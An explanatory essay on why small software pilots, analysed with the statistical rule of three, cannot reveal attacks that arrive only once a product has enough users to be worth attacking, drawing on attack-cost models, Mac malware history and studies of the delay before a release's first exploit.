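# What small pilot deployments cannot reveal about risks that grow with attacker attention

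## What a small pilot measures

A pilot is a release of a product to a small, often selected group of users, meant to find problems before wider release. Software companies often run pilots, under names such as beta test, early access and limited preview. A few hundred or a few thousand people get the product, the company watches what happens for days or months, and if little goes wrong, it lets more people in.

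A pilot differs from a laboratory test mainly in who chooses the inputs. In the laboratory, the maker's staff decide what to try, on machines they set up themselves, so they mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Pilot users bring their own computers, habits and odd requests. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, laboratory tests fall short because the test environment never quite matches the live one and the tests probably do not cover every situation.

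That chapter is about the canary release, which is similar to a pilot but short and highly automated. Engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version for a limited time, compare its errors with those of the old version, and then continue the rollout or reverse it. In the chapter's example, the new version has a defect that makes 20% of its requests fail. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of all of it, reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%, and engineers can still see the 20% failure rate if they look at the new version's errors separately.

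According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, very few of the company's launches reach the whole world at a set time. A new server program might go onto a few machines in one data centre, then all the machines there, then machines everywhere, with a period of observation at each step. New features often go to between 1 and 10% of users first. Some new services admit a limited number of people a day, or let existing users invite their friends.

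Autonomous-vehicle safety researchers have put the same idea into mathematics. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator limits the risk at first and uses each stretch of safe operation to support a cautious prediction about the next. This depends on the next stretch being like the last one, as it is for many failures.

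### Accidents and attacks

An accidental failure is harm that arises in ordinary use without anyone trying to cause it, while an adversarial failure is harm that someone worked to cause. An electronic door lock can fail either way. If the locks in an office building need power to open, a storm that cuts the power traps people inside, which is an accidental failure. The usual remedy is a lock that opens when the power goes out, but a burglar who knows this can cut the power and walk in, which is an adversarial failure. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on a Google security textbook, uses the lock to show that designers may have to trade one kind of safety against the other. The building's owner could learn a good deal from ten years of storms about people getting stuck, but very little about burglars.

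*Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins, Huska and Barnason, describes both an accident and an attack. In March 2012, a cat damaged a power supply near one of Google's Belgian data centres, starting a chain of failures that corrupted some data. In 1986, the systems administrator Clifford Stoll noticed a small accounting error and spent ten months tracking down the person behind it, who was stealing government secrets. Unlike the cat, an attacker can look for the power supply whose loss would do the most damage and come back with a better plan.

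In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, with Satan's computer, where a hostile opponent chooses answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier adds in *Security Engineering* that engineers have researched Murphy's computer extensively and that many critical programs can withstand it. Pilots and the statistics people use to interpret them belong to this tradition of work on chance failures.

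### The rule of three

If nothing goes wrong during a pilot, the failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that no failure occurred during the pilot. The remaining question is how high the rate could be.

Let each trial fail with probability p, the same every time, and let no trial influence another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high p. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would have given the clean run a chance below 5%. The largest p that survives solves the equation

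(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The approximation is good for n above 30 and tolerable below that. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

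Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate for the old agent. So this result does not establish that the new agent is no worse than the old one.

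Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk of that outcome still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

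Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome, an AI agent that operates a web browser, with 1,000 users. If a software pilot of that size ran for 90 days without an incident, it would cover 90,000 user-days, and the bound on the incident rate would be 3/90,000, or about 3.3 incidents per 100,000 user-days. If the product then went to 10 million users, the same rate would mean about 333 incidents a day. At that rate, the pilot would have had three incidents on average and a 5% chance of having none.

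The figure of 333 is a ceiling, and the most likely number may be far lower. Winkler and colleagues object to treating the bound as an estimate and prefer to combine the clean record with what people knew beforehand. In the contrast-agent case, they suppose that doctors expect the new agent to resemble the old one and are 95% sure that its risk is less than five times as high. The 167 patients without a reaction then lower the 95% limit from 1.8% to 0.11% and put the chance that the next patient reacts at 0.022%. A company with good records from earlier, similar releases can reasonably use the same method for crashes and lost files. It is much less clear where a company would get a starting estimate for attacks on a kind of product that nobody has yet tried to attack.

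### What the bound assumes

The derivation needs four things to be true:

- The trials are independent of each other.
- The failure rate stays constant.
- The pilot's users resemble the later users.
- Someone notices every incident.

Any of these assumptions can fail even without an attacker. For instance, ninety days with one person are not ninety independent trials. If a fault depends on something fixed about each user's computer, the pilot has 1,000 trials, not 90,000. The bound is then 0.3% of users, or 30,000 people out of 10 million. If users and staff notice only one incident in ten, the bound on the true rate is ten times higher, and the 333 incidents a day become 3,333. Detection also depends on what the engineers monitor. Google recommends error codes and response times as the main signals for its example service, but a data leak need not affect either. A footnote in the same chapter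 excludes incidents such as data leaks from its calculation of what a canary release puts at risk.

A rate that changes with size can also surprise people when nobody intends harm. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a password manager that Google engineers had built for a small group of system administrators. It ran for five years without an outage. In September 2012, the transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company buses had changed, and so many looked it up that the main server and its backup failed one after the other. Five years without an outage were poor evidence of how the system would handle that many users at once. Still, engineers can find this kind of fault before it hurts anyone by generating artificial traffic or adding users in steps.

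Attackers do more damage to the assumptions, and adding users does not repair it. Anderson and Needham give an example from one of Britain's largest banks, which wanted to let customers withdraw some cash while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that the cash machine could check it without contacting the mainframe. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a criminal with card-encoding equipment changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed in his own PIN and took the other person's money.

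Honest customers don't re-encode their cards, so their ordinary withdrawals would not have exposed the flaw whether the bank's pilot had a thousand customers or a million. After the criminal worked out the trick, he taught it to others. One success therefore led to more, which breaks the assumption of independence, and the fraud rate rose from zero without any change in the system, which breaks the assumption of a constant rate. A bank would also have been unlikely to pick him for a pilot. Thefts also differ from failures caused by a software bug because a thief has reasons to hide them.

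Attacks cause a × s incidents per user-day, where a is the number of attacks per user-day and s is the chance that an attack succeeds. A pilot with few or no incidents puts an upper limit on this product, but only for the level of a during the pilot. If a was close to zero, s could still have almost any value.

In an invented example, half of all attacks succeed, and there is one attack per million user-days during the pilot. The company should expect 0.045 successful attacks in 90,000 user-days, so there is about a 96% chance that the pilot has none. The company then opens the product to 10 million users, attackers take an interest, and a rises to one attack per thousand user-days. That gives 5,000 successful attacks a day, fifteen times the ceiling of 333. The ceiling was calculated correctly and the product is no weaker than it was in the pilot, but attacks per user-day have increased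 a thousandfold.

A pilot with ten times as many user-days would have cut the bound to a tenth, but the new bound would still hold only at a rate of one attack per million user-days. If there were no attacks, no number of user-days would give any information about s. A pilot large enough to draw real attackers would be informative, but its users would suffer the losses the pilot was supposed to prevent. Alternatively, a red team (people or programs that attack a product on its maker's behalf) can supply the attacks. A red team can measure s for the attacks it tries, but whether repeated attacks of that kind support a forecast at full scale is a separate question.

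Reliability researchers have long known about this limit. Their standard model treats failures as independent random processes with known distributions. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche judge this model acceptable for hardware faults, roughly acceptable for most software bugs, and "Not OK for attacks". Others have hoped to apply reliability methods to security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* builds on an analogy between a system failure and a security breach, but presents the work as tentative and lists questions that researchers would have to answer before taking it further.

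### Three gaps that look alike

A pilot's clean record can mislead because there were too few trials, because its users were unlike the later ones, or because attackers had not yet come. These causes need different remedies, but they look the same from inside the company because in each case there were no incidents.

Running more trials reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too few, but slowly. To bring the ceiling down from 333 incidents a day to one, the company in the example would need 30 million user-days without an incident, which is 1,000 users for 82 years or about 333,000 users for 90 days. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, warns that confirming very low failure rates may require more failure-free operation than is feasible.

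People who volunteer for an early release probably know more about computers than most, and correcting for that takes other kinds of people, not another thousand similar volunteers. Until they are recruited, the evidence from the first volunteers keeps some of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case with assumed numbers, in which a self-driving system moves to a new operating environment. In that case, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old environment can stand in for about 120 in the new one, even though the new environment is milder, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios against 14%.

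Neither remedy makes up for the missing attackers, because neither gives anyone a new reason to attack the product. Running the pilot for another 90 days halves the calculated bound, and replacing the enthusiasts with a thousand more typical people gives a fairer picture of ordinary use. The passage of time is also weak evidence of security, even when experts are free to look for flaws. Anderson and Needham mention two published protocols, which are short exchanges of messages that computers use to verify each other's identity. One had a serious flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, although the protocol was only three messages long. The other, which Needham had helped to design, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen.

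Those protocols at least had readers who looked for flaws out of professional interest. Criminals who want money will attack only if they expect to earn more than the attack costs to prepare, and stealing from only a thousand users may well not earn enough.

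## When a product becomes worth attacking

A criminal has to spend time and money on a product before the first victim brings in anything. He must learn how it works, find a flaw, write code to exploit it and arrange a way to turn access into cash. These expenses make up the fixed cost of the attack, F, which stays the same however many victims follow. There is also a cost c for each user he targets, such as the price of one more message. Let the product have N users, let an attack on any one of them succeed with probability s, and let each victim be worth v to the attacker. If he attacks all of them, his expected profit is

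N × s × v − F − N × c.

Setting the profit to zero and solving for N gives the attack threshold, the number of users above which he can expect the attack to pay:

N* = F / (s × v − c).

If c is larger than s × v, he loses money on each user he targets, and more users only add to the loss.

Suppose an attack has a fixed cost of $50,000 and a cost per target close to zero, compromises 1% of users, and earns $20 from each victim. An average user is then worth 20 cents to the attacker, who needs 250,000 users to break even. A pilot with 1,000 users would yield ten victims and $200, for a loss of $49,800. A cost of 5 cents per target would raise the break-even point to about 333,000 users, and a cost of 20 cents would make the attack unprofitable at any size. The threshold can also be expressed as value per victim. In the pilot, the attacker would recover the $50,000 only if each of the ten victims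 were worth at least $5,000.

These figures are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If F is between $5,000 and $500,000, s between 0.1% and 5%, and v between $1 and $100, all of which seem plausible, the threshold could be anywhere from 1,000 to 500 million users. A company can't use the formula to predict which month attackers will arrive. Attackers also differ, and the first to arrive will probably have unusually low costs.

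The value v is what the attacker keeps, which is often much less than the victim loses. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the transfer and forward the money by an irreversible method. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper, that the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords does. In the market he describes, hijacked computers in developed countries sold for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand, so an attacker who took over every computer in a 1,000-user pilot could have sold them all for less than $200.

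### Harm can grow faster than the number of users

The calculation so far holds s constant, as if the attacker builds one attack and it works on 1% of users at any scale. But a larger product repays more effort, and more effort can buy a better attack. In the simplest version, attackers' total effort rises in proportion to the number of users, and the chance of success rises in proportion to effort. Then s = k × N for some constant k, and the expected number of victims is

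N × s = k × N².

Doubling the number of users quadruples the number of victims. This can't continue indefinitely, because some users will be immune to any given attack, so we assume that s levels off at 10%. If s is 1% at 250,000 users, the numbers are as follows.

| Users | Share compromised | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| 250,000 | 1% | 2,500 |
| 2.5 million | 10% | 250,000 |
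| 10 million | 10% | 1 million |

If a company somehow knew the exact rate in its pilot, 0.04 victims per thousand users, and assumed that rate would hold, it would expect 400 victims rather than a million at 10 million users.

Both assumptions can fail. Effort may not rise smoothly, because attackers who want money make no effort below their threshold. Harm may therefore stay at zero for a long time and then jump, which is even harder to forecast from a pilot. Extra effort may also have diminishing returns. If the chance of success grows only with the square root of effort, while effort still rises in proportion to users, the number of victims grows as N to the power 1.5. Defences may also improve, since a company with ten million users can usually afford more security staff than a company with a thousand, and Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are very visible. If better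 defence lowers s as fast as extra effort raises it, harm grows only in proportion to the number of users.

The assumption that effort is proportional to users is also only a guess. An attacker who maximises profit would choose his spending, E, to suit the prize. If s = b√E for some constant b, his profit is N × v × b√E − E, which is largest when √E = N × v × b / 2. The chance of success, s, is then N × v × b² / 2, which is proportional to N, so the number of victims again grows with N² until s levels off. Returns still diminish, but he makes up for this by spending in proportion to N² instead of N. Real attackers may not follow any of these formulas exactly, but as long as s depends on N, a company can't assume that the s from its pilot will hold in the full release.

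### Why most attacks miss most people

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley asks why only a small fraction of the internet's close to two billion users seemed to become victims each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. His answer depends on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of targets. A scalable attack costs hardly more for a million targets than for a thousand. Self-spreading viruses are scalable, and so are identical phishing emails sent to many people to trick them into giving up passwords. A targeted attack needs work on each person, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. In spear phishing, for example, the attacker researches each recipient and writes a tailored message.

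In the threshold, a scalable attack has a c near zero and needs a large N. A targeted attack has a large c, so it makes sense only against people worth far more than average, and only if the attacker can identify them from outside. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. So a thief who has to work on each victim separately has good reason to ignore almost everyone.

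Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, counting failures as well as successes. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An insecure practice can therefore survive for years without much harm. Some evidence suggests that even large operations earn little. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned $2.7 million. But criminals can misjudge their prospects, and an attack that loses money may still hurt people before the attacker gives up.

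A pilot is too small for most scalable attacks, and few of its users probably stand out enough to attract a targeted one. Its users are also hard to find. Herley describes an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is a viable victim. Such an attacker needs a visible clue that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among other people.

Suppose a pilot is so small that only one message recipient in 10,000 uses the product, and each message costs a tenth of a cent. Reaching one user then costs $10, while the average user in the example above is worth 20 cents, so the attack would lose money even with no fixed cost. If the product grows until one recipient in 20 uses it, reaching a user costs 2 cents. Growth therefore lowers the cost per target as well as raising the number of targets. A leaked list of the pilot's users would have a similar effect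 on cost without any growth.

### A forecast for the Mac

The Mac is a long-running test of these ideas because for decades it was a small platform beside a much larger one. MIT Technology Review (2004) gave the usual explanation for the scarcity of Mac malware (malicious software), which was that attackers had little reason to write a program that would affect 4% of computers when they could spend the same time writing one that would affect 96%.

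O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, put a number on the point at which this would change. In his model, an attacker chooses between Windows computers and Macs, and every computer is worth the same to him. All the Windows users run antivirus software, which stops a share d of attacks, and none of the Mac users do. If Macs have a market share of m, the Macs are worth m to the attacker and the Windows machines (1 − d) × (1 − m). The two are equal when

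m = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

The Mac becomes the better target at a share of 50% with no antivirus software, about 17% when d is 80%, and 9% when d is 90%. Better protection on Windows therefore makes Macs more attractive targets, even though the Macs themselves haven't changed.

This is a different test from the attack threshold, which depends only on whether an attack makes a profit. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* (2012) put about 17% of Mac users at roughly 10 million people, which implies some 60 million Mac users, or 240 times the threshold of 250,000 in the earlier example. Attacks on Macs may well have been profitable for years, but criminals had limited time and attacks on Windows paid better. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) illustrates O'Donnell's reasoning with a Windows share of 85% and a Mac share of 4%. If 80% of attacks on Macs fail, attackers should prefer Windows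 unless about 99% of attacks on Windows fail.

A new product can become worth attacking and still be left alone because attackers have a better target. That would change if the better target improved its defences.

### Flashback came early

In April 2012, a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). Kaspersky's *Cyber Threats in April 2012* (2012) puts the total at more than 748,000 by the end of the month. Flashback posed as an update to Adobe's Flash player, and later versions installed themselves through a flaw in the widely used Java software. The operators hijacked search results on infected computers for click fraud, collecting advertising money for clicks that no real customer chose to make.

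The Mac's share was then about 11%, well short of 17%. The size of the forecast's miss depends on how share is measured. *Big Mac Attack* gives the Mac roughly 7% of the market worldwide and more than 10% in the US. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reports that Macs accounted for between 11.7% and 17.6% of visits to popular websites in the US, Canada and several European countries. An attacker who cared only about the richest markets might have thought the Mac had already reached the threshold.

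O'Donnell gave another explanation in an April 2012 article on MacSurfer, saying that antivirus programs had become more effective than the 80% he had assumed. In a test that March, the best program detected 99.7% of malware samples and the worst 93.1%. If the formula uses 93%, the Mac's threshold falls to 6.5%, a share that Apple had passed years earlier.

This explanation overcorrects. If d is 93%, the forecast was several years too early rather than too late. If d is 99.7%, the threshold would be 0.3%, and Macs should have been the better target even in 2003, when they made up less than 1.5% of the world's desktop computers. Malware that testers have already collected is also probably easier to detect than newly released malware, so d may be well below either figure for an attacker with a new program.

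The model also leaves out the effort of switching, as O'Donnell acknowledged. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that writing malware for another operating system means learning new skills and getting new software, and that it takes time to build the markets and tools that already existed around Windows. If the work needed up front were large, it would delay attacks even after the Mac had become the better target.

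Competition between attackers has the opposite effect. The model compares all the Windows machines with all the Macs, which assumes that one attacker could have either group to himself. If k equally capable gangs share the Windows victims and a newcomer can have the Macs alone, the threshold drops to (1 − d) / (k + 1 − d). With d at 80% and two gangs on Windows, the threshold is 9%, which the Mac had already passed at 11%. Herley notes that scalable attacks attract competition, so this is a reasonable change to the model, though nobody knows what k should be.

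Flashback was also helped by Apple's delay in fixing Java, which had little to do with market share. According to *OS X Mass Exploitation*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, Oracle, which makes Java, fixed one of the flaws on 15 February 2012. Attacks began by 10 March, and Apple did not release its own fix until 3 April, 48 days after Oracle. Attackers could therefore use a known flaw on Macs without discovering a new one. A year earlier, the security company F-Secure had similarly linked the spread of fake antivirus programs for the Mac to a cheap way of reaching victims through manipulated Google image search results. It predicted that the boom would end when Google fixed the problem.

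The person behind Flashback may also have already had much of the expertise. Krebs on Security (2013) traced the program to a man in Russia who frequented forums about manipulating search engines and appeared to claim privately that he had written it. Someone who already knew how to make money from search traffic would have needed less up-front work than a beginner. Flashback fits the idea that a growing platform attracts attackers, but it gives little support to 17% or any other particular threshold.

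### Mac malware up to 2026

Kaspersky's count of Mac malware rose from almost nothing in 2003 to about 250 instances in April 2012. *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026) describes the Mac as "no longer a niche target". The most common new type in 2025 was the stealer, a program that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. Many stealers are copies of older ones. A stealer's developer typically sells it as a service and separate teams find the victims, so no single criminal needs to know how to do both.

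In 2012, Antti Tikkanen of F-Secure told Scientific American that there was no real market for Mac malware or tools to write it, and that this kept the number of attackers down. A construction kit for Mac malware had appeared the year before, and Computerwoche quotes O'Donnell as saying at the time that people were "testing the waters". There is a real market now. MacTech (2025), summarising a report by the security lab Moonlock, puts the price of an entry-level Mac stealer at $1,000 a month, down from $3,000. If an average user is worth 20 cents, as before, the price cut lowers the threshold from 15,000 users to 5,000. The true thresholds would be higher, because the customer must also pay to spread the program.

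Attackers no longer have to choose between Windows and the Mac. According to Moonlock (2026), many campaigns in the first half of 2026 used Mac and Windows programs against the same victims at the same time, and ran both from the same servers. For these attackers, a Mac version is worthwhile if it earns back its extra cost, even if the Mac is less profitable than Windows.

Much Mac malware still relies on simple methods. Moonlock found that adware, which makes money by forcing advertising on people, accounts for the largest share of detections on Macs. AppleInsider's *Mac malware doesn't need a security flaw when users do the work* (2026) reports that adware is gaining ground and that attackers use browser scams to get people to bypass Apple's protections. An attacker who can persuade a user to do this avoids the expense of finding a security flaw. Some running costs are also low. Microsoft's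 *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) links more than 30 web domains to one Mac stealer, whose operators changed domains quickly to avoid detection but left the program's behaviour much the same.

The growth of Mac malware broadly fits the market-share explanation. Wardle cites a Moonlock estimate that the Mac's share rose by 60% in three years. But stealers also became cheaper to rent, and cryptocurrency wallets gave thieves something valuable to take, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from market share. Several of the reports come from companies that sell security software. MacTech reports 17% more stealer variants and 67% more variants of backdoors, which give attackers lasting access to a computer, but these are counts of programs, not victims.

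### When users can leave

O'Donnell treats market share as given, but in Arce's model users choose platforms while attackers choose targets. Users prefer the larger platform because more people use it and more software runs on it, but they lose those benefits if an attack succeeds. Attackers also prefer the larger platform, unless it is too well defended.

Let w₁ and w₂ be the chances that an attack on each platform succeeds, and let m be the first platform's share. An attacker's expected gain from the first platform is w₁ × m². The share counts twice, once as the size of the prize and once as the proportion of users who chose that platform. In equilibrium, attackers are indifferent between the two platforms, so w₁ × m² = w₂ × (1 − m)², and therefore

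m / (1 − m) = √(w₂ / w₁).

A platform must be a quarter as vulnerable as its rival to keep twice as many users, and a hundredth as vulnerable to keep ten times as many. This resembles the earlier result that harm can grow with the square of the user count. It also gives a company another reason to keep improving its defences as it grows, since users may otherwise leave.

The exact relation is hard to believe as a description of real markets. Arce puts Windows at 91% of personal computers and the Mac at 7.5%, a ratio of about twelve to one. The formula then implies that Windows is almost 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac, but Tikkanen saw no big difference in security between recent versions of the two. Price, available software and habit presumably explain most of Windows's lead, and Arce deliberately leaves competition over price and innovation out of the model.

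### Attackers who don't wait for growth

People wrote viruses for the Mac long before it was a profitable target. The Eclectic Light Company's *Macs had malware long before Mac OS X* (2024) dates the first to 1987, three years after the Mac went on sale. In *Virus Killers*, Schneier (1994) tested antivirus programs against 52 known Mac viruses, when PC users faced many hundreds. The difference is consistent with the Mac's smaller market share, but Schneier gives another reason, that Mac viruses were relatively hard to write.

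Money was rarely the motive for early Mac viruses. *Viruses and the Macintosh* (Harley, 2000) lists about 40 viruses and related threats, many of which beeped, displayed a joke or caused crashes by accident. One displayed a message of peace on 2 March 1988 and then deleted itself. Another carried a message, quoted in Graham Cluley's *History of Mac malware*, that described its author as a mischievous 14-year-old and supported Michael Dukakis for president. Harley also describes Scores, a virus aimed at two applications that never went on general release, so whoever wrote it evidently did not care how many users they had.

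A product with few users can also hold a lot of money. A cryptocurrency contract is a program that holds and pays out funds, and a flaw in its code may let a thief take the whole balance at once. If a contract holds $5 million for 200 people and an attack costs $50,000 to prepare, a 1% chance of success is enough to break even. The thief may not need money mules either, because most cryptocurrency payments cannot be reversed.

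Ordinary software can have the same problem if its users are rich enough. Apple World Today's *Moonlock Lab report investigates Go-based modular stealer plaguing macOS users* (2026) describes a Mac stealer built solely to empty cryptocurrency holdings above $10,000. If every user in a 1,000-person pilot had that much, compromising 1% of them would bring in $100,000, twice the fixed cost in the earlier example. Software developers are another valuable group, and they are likely to volunteer for early releases. Moonlock explains that a developer who can publish widely used code may unwittingly infect hundreds of thousands of other people.

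Attack tools built for one product can also lower the cost of attacking another, because an attacker only has to adapt them. If adapting them costs $100 and the average user is worth 20 cents, the threshold is 500 users, and a pilot of 1,000 is worth attacking. Tools are most likely to be reusable when a new product contains standard components, as the Mac did with Java. A pilot of a completely new kind of product is better protected, but only until someone develops the first tools for attacking it.

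A political attacker may care about only one person. Seth Hardy of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab warned that many more new variants of Mac malware were targeting human-rights organisations (Greenberg, 2012). A product's growth matters to such an attacker mainly because it makes the target more likely to be a user. If one person in 100,000 is a target, a pilot of 1,000 randomly chosen people has about a 1% chance of including one, while a product with 10 million users would have about a hundred.

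Curious researchers may also attack a much-discussed product while it is still in its pilot, and a company should welcome most of them. TUAW notes that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own broke into Macs in 2009, 2010 and 2011, partly because the Mac's reputation for security made success more impressive. They reported the flaws to Apple and kept quiet until it had fixed them. The interest of such researchers is a poor guide to when criminals will arrive.

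### AI and the cost of an attack

AI tools can lower both the fixed cost and the cost per target. The threshold falls in proportion to the fixed cost, so a drop from $50,000 to $5,000 would lower the threshold from 250,000 users to 25,000. A 1,000-user pilot would be worth attacking at 20 cents a user only if the fixed cost fell below $200.

Savings on one part of the work have a limited effect. If $20,000 of the original $50,000 goes on writing code and AI makes the code free, the attacker still has to pay $30,000 to find victims and get the money out, so the threshold falls only to 150,000 users. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's savings are partial in this way. According to Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, AI mostly helped criminals with separate steps, such as developing malware, delivering it and keeping it running on infected computers. Fully autonomous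 operations were not the norm, and attackers often reused established methods once they had broken in. Criminals' use of AI may, however, lag well behind what the tools allow.

A lower cost per target could change more. Florêncio and Herley's argument about the dog's name depends on the cost of researching a million people. Suppose a person would need $5 worth of time to research a bank customer and write a convincing message, and a program can do it for 2 cents. At an average gain of 20 cents, the attack used to lose money on every customer and now makes 18 cents on each. With a fixed cost of $50,000, the threshold is about 278,000 users, whereas before, no number of users would have made the attack profitable. The program in effect turns a targeted attack into a scalable one, and the personal message may also raise the chance of success.

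If searching for flaws becomes cheap enough, attackers may stop choosing products one at a time. Suppose an AI search costs $20 per product and finds a usable flaw in one product out of 50, so each flaw costs $1,000 on average. A flaw in the pilot from the earlier example, worth $200, would still not cover that cost, but a flaw in a cryptocurrency contract holding $5,000 would, even if the contract had only one user. If each search cost only $2, a flaw would cost $100 on average, and the pilot would be worth searching too.

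## Why attacks arrive late

A product can pass the attack threshold, and so be worth attacking, several months before the company sees any incidents. Attackers need time to learn how the product works. They may be busy with older attacks that still earn money, and someone who already has a working attack may wait to use it until there are more potential victims.

### The honeymoon period

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the delay. It covers 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. The honeymoon period is the time from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw. A release has a "positive honeymoon" if this period is longer than the time from that flaw to the next one.

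This was true of 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years. The median ratio of the honeymoon to the gap between the first and second flaws was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases alone. These were some of the most widely used programs in the world, so a shortage of potential victims can't explain the wait.

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after release, because the easy ones trouble many people at once. Developers fix those, and the remaining bugs are harder to trigger, so reports slow down. Reported vulnerabilities in Windows XP instead increased, from 28 in its first year to 119 when it was about six years old, in the first year of its successor, Vista. Some of that increase probably came from more people looking for flaws in software generally. Still, a company that sees bug reports decline during a pilot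 could easily conclude that the product is becoming stable, even though attackers are only starting to study it.

### How large is the effect?

The natural comparison for the 62% figure is 50%, so it is less impressive than it looks. If flaws are found at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw and the wait from the first to the second follow the same distribution, so the first wait is longer half the time. That would give about 350 positive honeymoons in 700 releases, with a standard deviation of 13. The actual number is 81 higher, which is too large a difference to be chance if the releases were independent.

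The honeymoons are not independent, since one flaw in shared code can end the honeymoon of several versions of a program. If each of the 38 packages counted only once, 62% would mean about 24 positive honeymoons, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between that and what it would be if every honeymoon were independent. The share of positive honeymoons also varied by year, from 49% in 2004 to 71% in 2002.

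The two headline figures are at least consistent. If people find flaws at a constant rate until the first flaw and at r times that rate afterwards, the honeymoon is longer than the next gap with probability r / (1 + r), and the median ratio of honeymoon to gap is r. With r = 1.54, 61% of releases should have a positive honeymoon, close to the 62% in the data.

The breakdown by type of software is harder to accept. Clark and colleagues give a median ratio of 1.23 for open-source releases, whose code anyone can read, and 1.48 for closed-source ones. Both are below the overall median of 1.54, but a combined group's median cannot be higher than the medians of both its parts. The breakdown covers 508 open-source and 171 closed-source releases, so it omits 21 of the 700. These could explain the discrepancy only if all 21 had high ratios and no more than ten of the other releases fell between their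 own group's median and 1.54. The simple model above would put about 28 open-source releases in that range, so a difference in method or an error seems more likely. If the two lower medians are right, the model gives about 56% positive honeymoons, and the effect is roughly half as large as it first appears.

Another adjustment removes the effect altogether. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public at release because the maker had carried them over from an earlier version. Adjusting for these flaws lowers the median honeymoon to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, the ratio a constant rate would give.

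So discovery probably does not speed up much after the first flaw. The evidence for a long wait before that first flaw is stronger, and the wait matters more for a pilot. The median wait was between 83 and 110 days, so a 90-day pilot of a typical release from this sample would end before the first public flaw about half the time. That is true even with millions of users outside the pilot to attract attackers, which a real pilot does not have.

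The dates are also publication dates, which the researchers used because nobody can directly observe when a flaw is discovered. An attacker may have found a flaw months earlier and used it quietly. A honeymoon is therefore a period without public reports, and attackers may have been exploiting some of these releases the whole time.

### Familiar code

If attackers are slow because they have to learn the product, they should be faster when they already know part of it. Clark and colleagues found signs of this. In their data, 77% of the first flaws also affected an earlier version, and the median honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws in reused code. A product built mostly from standard parts would probably have a shorter honeymoon in a pilot than one built from scratch.

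Attackers can keep learning after the first success. One flaw may show them where to look for similar ones, leave them with useful tools, or attract others who now know that the product can be broken. *Blood in the Water*, a short paper by Clark, Blaze and Smith, discusses this pattern. Its examples include the protocol that Needham helped to design, whose flaw went unnoticed for seventeen years. A published attack in 1995 was followed by four in the next year and four more in the year after that. These are small numbers, and the attackers were academics who wanted to publish.

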